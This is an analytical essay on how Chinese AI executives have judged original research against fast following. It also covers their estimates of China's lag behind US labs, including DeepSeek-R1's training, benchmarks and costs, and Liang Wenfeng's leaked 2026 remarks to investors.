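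### Wang Xiaochuan's mixture of research and application

Wang Xiaochuan is also known for stressing original research, but his interviews of 2023 and 2024 give that reputation only limited support. When he founded Baichuan in April 2023, he spoke of his "technological idealism", according to TMTPost's *Sogou Founder Wang Xiaochuan Aims to Create China's OpenAI* (2023). As that title suggests, he aimed to build a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI. He expected to catch up with ChatGPT within the year, and with "ChatGPT4 and ChatGPT5" in two years at the earliest, probably three.

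Wang was far too pessimistic about GPT-4, which a Chinese model passed after 13 months by Epoch AI's count. But three years was a very good guess for GPT-5, which didn't exist yet. CAISI found in the spring of 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched it. Wang also distinguished between how far behind China was and how long it would take to catch up, which few of his rivals did. In Bloomberg's 2023 *China Lures Billionaires Into Race to Catch U.S. in AI*, he said that China was three years behind but might not need three years to catch up.

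He wanted both research and products from the start. That September he released the Baichuan2 models, which he said made Llama 2 obsolete as China's shared open model. TMTPost's *Baichuan Intelligence Claims Its Product Surpasses Meta's Llama* (2023) reports that he also announced a research fund with the China Computer Federation and that Baichuan expected to launch a "super application" in early 2024.

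The fullest account of his position is an interview with Tencent News in September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. He said Baichuan would follow the US where it was ahead and try for a breakthrough in medicine. A slogan attributed to him, that Baichuan is a step slower on ideals and faster on application, isn't in the interview but describes this plan fairly well. But when his engineers wanted to copy Sora, he stopped them because he thought video generation neither made models more intelligent nor served Baichuan's business.

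Baichuan had done some research of its own on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. It had used classical Chinese poetry to train Baichuan 3 this way, because a program can check the number of characters, the tones and the rhymes. The model also began to write properly matched parallel lines without being taught to. Wang thought the approach was close to that of OpenAI's o1, but it lacked the written chain of thought, and he admitted that OpenAI was ahead.

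In April 2025 he announced in an open letter that Baichuan would concentrate on medicine. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Pivots to Health as Rivalry Heats Up* (2025) presents this as an attempt to survive after DeepSeek's rise. That may explain the timing, but health care was among his aims when he founded the company, and he told Tencent News that in 2023 he hadn't dared to talk about it loudly. He was therefore returning to an early aim and giving up much of the general race. After months of silence, Baichuan released the medical model M2 in August 2025, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI*.

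### The case for following

Following costs less than original research, and judging by Wang's own figures, it was getting faster. He said that matching GPT-4 had taken perhaps 18 months and that matching o1 might take nine, with rough imitations appearing in one or two. More people and money had entered the field, and developers could learn from open-source projects. They could also distil OpenAI's models, which he thought was why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched o1 after four months, sooner than he had estimated.

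Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, generalised the point in January 2026. He said in Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* that once someone has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can catch up fast and sometimes do better. If he is right, it can be rational to let US labs pay for the failed experiments.

Published work also reaches competitors. Waves asked Liang whether others would soon copy MLA, and he replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection and that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team. This is a reasonable answer for a company, but it weakens his case for the country. If American labs can copy Chinese inventions as quickly as Chinese labs copy American ones, original research brings a lead of months at best. Liang would say that a team that has made one invention is more likely to make the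 next, which may be true, but one good model was little evidence for it.

Robin Li questioned the value of building so many large models. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said in Shenzhen in November 2023, according to the South China Morning Post (2023). Reuters' *Baidu CEO warns China's rush to develop AI models risks wasting resources* adds that he compared large models to operating systems, of which developers need only a few. He cited a count of 238 Chinese models in October, up from 79 in June.

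Li and Liang disagree less than it appears. Li attacked companies that build the same kind of model again and again, and Liang also thought little of copying. Liang expected only two or three of the other six leading start-ups to survive, and he was happy for other companies to build applications on DeepSeek's models. They differed mainly over which companies should supply the few models that everyone else would use, and each had his own company in mind.

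Some investors avoided AI models entirely. In TMTPost's *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days* (2023), Wei Zhe of Jia Yu Capital argues that the top companies take 60 to 70 percent of any internet market and that China has room for at most two winners. When Waves asked Liang about Zhu Xiaohu of GSR Ventures, as an example of an investor who believes in the market, Liang called Zhu's position consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast. He said America's most profitable companies had built deep technical foundations first. But his argument leaves out the many companies that did deep research and went bankrupt.

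At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, made the best objection to building applications. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates his exchange with Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Li pointed to China's success with mobile apps and argued that a small model built for one task can score as well as GPT-4 on that task and cost less. Zhang replied that a general model can replace such products. He said that every OpenAI release bankrupted some companies and that ChatGPT had killed off translation software.

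Zhang's example is a strong argument against applications that sell little more than a model's ability, but a weaker one against those that rely on private data or close ties with customers. Wang had considered the same danger, and wanted better general models to improve his AI doctor instead of replacing it. He also thought medicine suited reinforcement learning because many diagnoses have a right answer to check against. It is still uncertain whether a specialised company keeps its advantage as general models improve.

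### Looking for evidence of originality

Benchmark scores can't show whether China's AI research is original, because a copied model and an original one can score the same. Paper counts don't help much either. Zhang told the panel that Chinese institutions took the top nine places for AI publications in Stanford's annual report, with MIT tenth, but he still wanted China to move from following to leading.

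A better test is whether a method was new when it was published and whether other developers then adopted it. MLA does well on both measures. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, the French Mistral Large 3 and the Indian Sarvam 105B among the models that use it. Sarvam's decision is especially good evidence because the company used MLA in its large model and an older design in its 30-billion-parameter one, so it evidently judged the method on its merits. Kimi K2, however, kept DeepSeek's recipe and scaled it up, which makes it partly an imitation of a Chinese original.

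Adoption is imperfect evidence of original research because it measures how useful an idea is better than how new it is, and because it leaves out the closed US labs. OpenAI may already have had something as good as MLA when DeepSeek-V2 came out. DeepSeek published its ideas and OpenAI mostly didn't, so a count of known inventions is biased in DeepSeek's favour.

The answer also depends on how strictly originality is defined. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo said that DeepSeek-R1 was not a breakthrough "from 0 to 1" like the transformer, but development "from 1 to 100", which he thought might have more impact. MLA would not count as a "0 to 1" breakthrough either, but neither would GPT-4, which was largely a bigger and better-trained transformer. Liang's distinction between originality and imitation therefore only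 holds as a matter of degree.

The most convincing evidence would be an important ability that a Chinese lab demonstrated first and US labs then had to reproduce. In September 2024 Chinese labs were still trying to reproduce US work, and Wang was estimating how long China would need to match o1. A Chinese lab could also show that it reached a given level of ability with less compute than any US lab had needed at the time, which would directly test Liang's factor of four. Tang Jie of Z.ai proposed a similar measure in January 2026, the gain in intelligence per unit of resources, but the leading US labs keep the necessary figures secret.

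## How did the estimates change after DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. OpenAI hid most of o1's steps and kept the model closed, while anyone could download R1 and read its full reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 was "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning. This claim of parity was narrower than Robin Li's "in any respect", and it was mostly right.

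Kai-Fu Lee cut his estimate of the gap soon after DeepSeek-R1 was released. But within a year, prominent Chinese researchers were warning that the gap might not be closing. In 2026, Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was at least a year behind.

### What R1 matched and what it cost

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek trained the model. They started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model from December 2024, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program rewarded the ones that reached the right answer in the right format. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones, giving each attempt the weight

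(its reward − the average reward of the 16) / the standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right and earn one point each, each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The fewer attempts are right, the more each right one counts. With no worked examples to copy, the model began to write longer solutions and check its own steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This first version mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the team used worked examples and further training to make the final R1 readable.

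OpenAI hadn't published its method, so R1 is better evidence of original research than a copy of Llama would be. But that evidence is weakened by the training data of R1's base model, V3, which included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it didn't include these answers deliberately.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. The scores are in percent:

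| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, somewhat behind in science and code editing, and far behind in recalling facts. Its lead on AIME, which has 30 questions, was less than a fifth of one question. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it couldn't easily use o1 from mainland China, so nobody had run the two models under identical conditions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's filter for leaked test questions could catch copied wording but not paraphrases.

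On the tests where R1 matched the December version of o1, it did so only five weeks later. Four months is a better estimate of how long DeepSeek took to match OpenAI's new approach, because OpenAI had already demonstrated what reasoning models could do with o1-preview in September. Neither figure covers OpenAI's next model, o3, which the company announced a month before R1 came out but didn't release until April.

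The claims about cost were less precise. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's emergence had wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market, and that some people doubted its account of how cheaply it had trained a model. That account was about V3, not R1, and put V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. A later version of the R1 paper put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1 therefore added about 5 percent to the cost of V3, and the $294,000 figure alone leaves out nearly all of the computing needed to build R1. Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase of the chips.

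### Kai-Fu Lee's shrinking gap

Lee is the only one of the five executives who gave figures that look comparable shortly before and shortly after R1. In May 2024 he had no figure yet. "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind," he told Rai (2024) in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*. He also said that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough to excite the public the way ChatGPT had excited Americans. His company, 01.AI, was launching Yi-Large, a large closed model priced much lower than GPT-4 Turbo. Lee compared the most expensive models to a giant spaceship that can't take you from Sacramento to San Francisco.

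That September he told a private-equity conference that the best Chinese models were six to nine months behind their US counterparts and less advanced ones about 15 months behind, according to NBC New York's *China's AI models lag their U.S. counterparts by 6 to 9 months*. Only the first figure is an estimate of China's lag, because that lag depends on the best Chinese model. The estimate was close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI later measured.

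By March 2025 he had lowered his estimate. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Standard, that China used to be six to nine months behind "in everything" but was now "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in some areas.

Lee's September estimate was for whole models, while his March estimate was for only some of the technologies that go into them, so the two do not show that the gap had halved in six months. He gave no new figure for the rest. He thought China had pulled ahead in infrastructure software, which helps a company get more out of its chips and can make a model cheaper without making it more capable. His March remarks were therefore consistent with the best Chinese model still being six months behind overall.

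He was probably right that the gap was narrowing, at least for a while. DeepSeek had taken four months to respond to o1-preview, and Recorded Future put the lag at three to six months that May. But by Epoch AI's count, the gap was back to eight months at the end of 2025.

Lee's business had changed as well. He told Reuters that investing in one's own models had become "courageous" for a start-up, given the tech giants' money and the speed of open-source development. 01.AI would instead help companies use existing models through a platform called Wanzhi, the name it had given its office assistant in 2024. Lee had a model to sell that year, but his new services became more valuable as free Chinese models improved, so praising DeepSeek did his business little harm. His admission that start-ups could hardly compete in building models is more convincing, because 01.AI had been trying to do so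 itself.

### Robin Li finds a new rival

Zhou Hongyi treated R1 as an opportunity. He publicly offered DeepSeek help from his company, 360, against the cyberattacks that followed the launch, and 360 added R1 to its AI search. This fitted both his 2024 view of Chinese companies as fast followers and 360's business, which didn't depend on owning the best general model.

In February 2025 Robin Li's Baidu connected R1 to its search engine and announced that it would make the next generation of Ernie open-source, although Li had told his staff five months earlier that open-source models had no advantage in business. In March Baidu launched a reasoning model, Ernie X1, and advertised it as equal to R1 at half the price. Two years earlier, Li had compared Ernie with ChatGPT rather than with a Chinese start-up's model.

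At Baidu's developer conference in Wuhan on 25 April, Li said that DeepSeek's model could handle only text, made things up too often, and was slow and expensive compared with other Chinese models.

Li was promoting a product that day, but his first two complaints were fair. R1 didn't process images or sound, and it answered only 30 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly. Liang seems to have accepted both points later. In a translated transcript of his 2026 investor meeting published by The Low Down, he says that hallucination (making things up) harms users but isn't a priority for DeepSeek. In the Chinese transcript, he treats image handling as a component that DeepSeek will add, not as the main route to intelligence. Li was judging a product while Liang was running a research programme, so they could agree on the faults but disagree about how much they mattered. None of Li's complaints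 shows how far China is behind the US, because a Chinese model can be worse than Ernie at some tasks and still be the closest to OpenAI's.

### The return of caution

On 10 January 2026, almost a year after R1, several leading Chinese model builders shared a stage at a summit in Beijing. Tang Jie had just taken his company, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), public in Hong Kong. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports his warning that the gap with the US may be widening. In Geopolitechs's translation, he said only that it "may not have narrowed", which could also mean that it had stayed the same.

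Chinese companies, including Tang's own, had been releasing strong open models, but his doubt could still be justified if US labs hold back their best models, as Anthropic soon did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The moderator then asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said 20 percent and called that optimistic. The Decoder reports the figure as less than 20 percent and the event as a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic. Both versions estimate the chance of taking the lead, which would be zero for a company that always stayed three months behind, even though its lag was short.

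Lin's reason was compute. He thought that the US had ten to 100 times as much, and that OpenAI could use much of it for research into next-generation models, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. He added that scarcity did force Chinese companies to make their software more efficient. But he also regretted a missed chance at Alibaba. In 2021 the company's chip designers asked him what kind of model they should design for, since a new chip takes three years, and he didn't dare to commit himself. The right answer turned out to be the transformer, which everyone was already using. If such hesitation was common, export controls explain only part of China's chip shortage.

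Yao Shunyu of Tencent was much more hopeful and thought it "highly likely" that a Chinese company would lead. The Decoder says he cited three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up, but in the transcript this period comes from the moderator's question. Yao said China would have to overcome its chipmaking bottleneck, find business customers willing to pay, and produce more people ready to bet on unproven ideas. He thought Chinese labs other than DeepSeek preferred certainty and cared too much about benchmarks. When asked which company would lead the next big change in method, he named OpenAI.

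Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) grouped Tencent with the pessimists, which doesn't fit Yao's answer. It also reported one analyst's suggestion that the speakers wanted to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. This is plausible, because companies that want chips have a reason to emphasise what they can't do without them. But that motive doesn't easily explain Yao's complaints about research culture.

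### Liang blames compute

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in late May 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang himself. He had answered investors' questions in a four-hour online meeting, and a purported record of the meeting spread on the Chinese internet in July. When Zhang reported on the document in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed that it was genuine.

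According to Zhang, DeepSeek believed that it trailed the leading US companies by about 12 to 18 months and wanted to cut the gap to three to six months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026), from the Taiwanese trade outlet Digitimes, gives a gap of six to 18 months for China's whole AI industry. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is within the second range but well below the first. If Liang did say 12 to 18 months, he may have been counting models that US labs hadn't yet released.

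Liang attributed the whole gap to resources. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of them only just delivered. He believed the largest US models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, against tens of billions in the largest Chinese ones. In the Chinese transcript, he estimated that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest. Huawei had promised DeepSeek about 16,000, or 8 percent of what it would need. He described the chip gap as "four times plus two years", because it took four Huawei chips to replace one from Nvidia and Huawei's arrived two years later.

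In 2024 he had told Waves that China's problem was a habit of imitation and a lack of confidence. Now he said that even the difference in talent came from compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. The change was partial. He had already complained about the chip bans in 2024, and R1 may have convinced him that DeepSeek no longer lacked confidence. He also still thought that exploratory research needs very few chips, according to The Low Down's translation. On this view, DeepSeek can invent a method with the chips it has but can't test it at the size of the largest US models.

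His estimate of efficiency changed even more. In 2024 he had guessed that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones. Now he said DeepSeek achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the US companies' compute. He presumably meant comparable with earlier US results, since DeepSeek couldn't have matched the newest US models if it was a year or more behind.

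Part of that saving comes from being late. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter each year, a lab that arrives 18 months later needs an eighth as much (4^1.5 = 8). To explain the rest, DeepSeek would have to be 20 / 8 = 2.5 times as efficient as US labs, or five times if it was only 12 months late. Either figure would turn the handicap of 2024 into an advantage. But it is unclear whether the one-twentieth figure refers to training one model or to all of a company's computing, and US companies also need chips to serve far more customers.

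Liang also contradicted the claim that compute explains the whole gap. Asked about the later stages of training, where OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily, he said that the gap lay mainly in high-quality data labelled by experts. He said more money or chips would hardly help, because US labs had started earlier and China needed about another year. Earlier, though, he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much labelling as its US rivals, and that half of its core researchers were now doing this work.

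He was speaking to investors and wanted to spend their money on chips as fast as he could buy them, so he had an interest in blaming compute. His estimate of the lag deserves more weight, because founders rarely gain by telling investors that they are more than a year behind. He also didn't expect the public to hear it, since the moderator had asked the audience not to record the meeting or share any figures, especially the number of chips.

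Within days of the leak, DeepSeek told some prospective investors that it was suspending a second funding round, in which it had hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of more than 480 billion yuan. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) attributes the suspension to Liang's displeasure and adds that the round might still go ahead. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, the posts that spread most widely were about Liang's reliance on Nvidia and China's gap with the US. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, focused more on what Liang called "restraint", giving up short-term profit to pursue human-level AI.

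ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was furious and delayed his plans to list the company on the stock market. It also highlights a remark that may have been more awkward for him than any estimate of how many months China was behind. Liang apparently said that his competitors needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".
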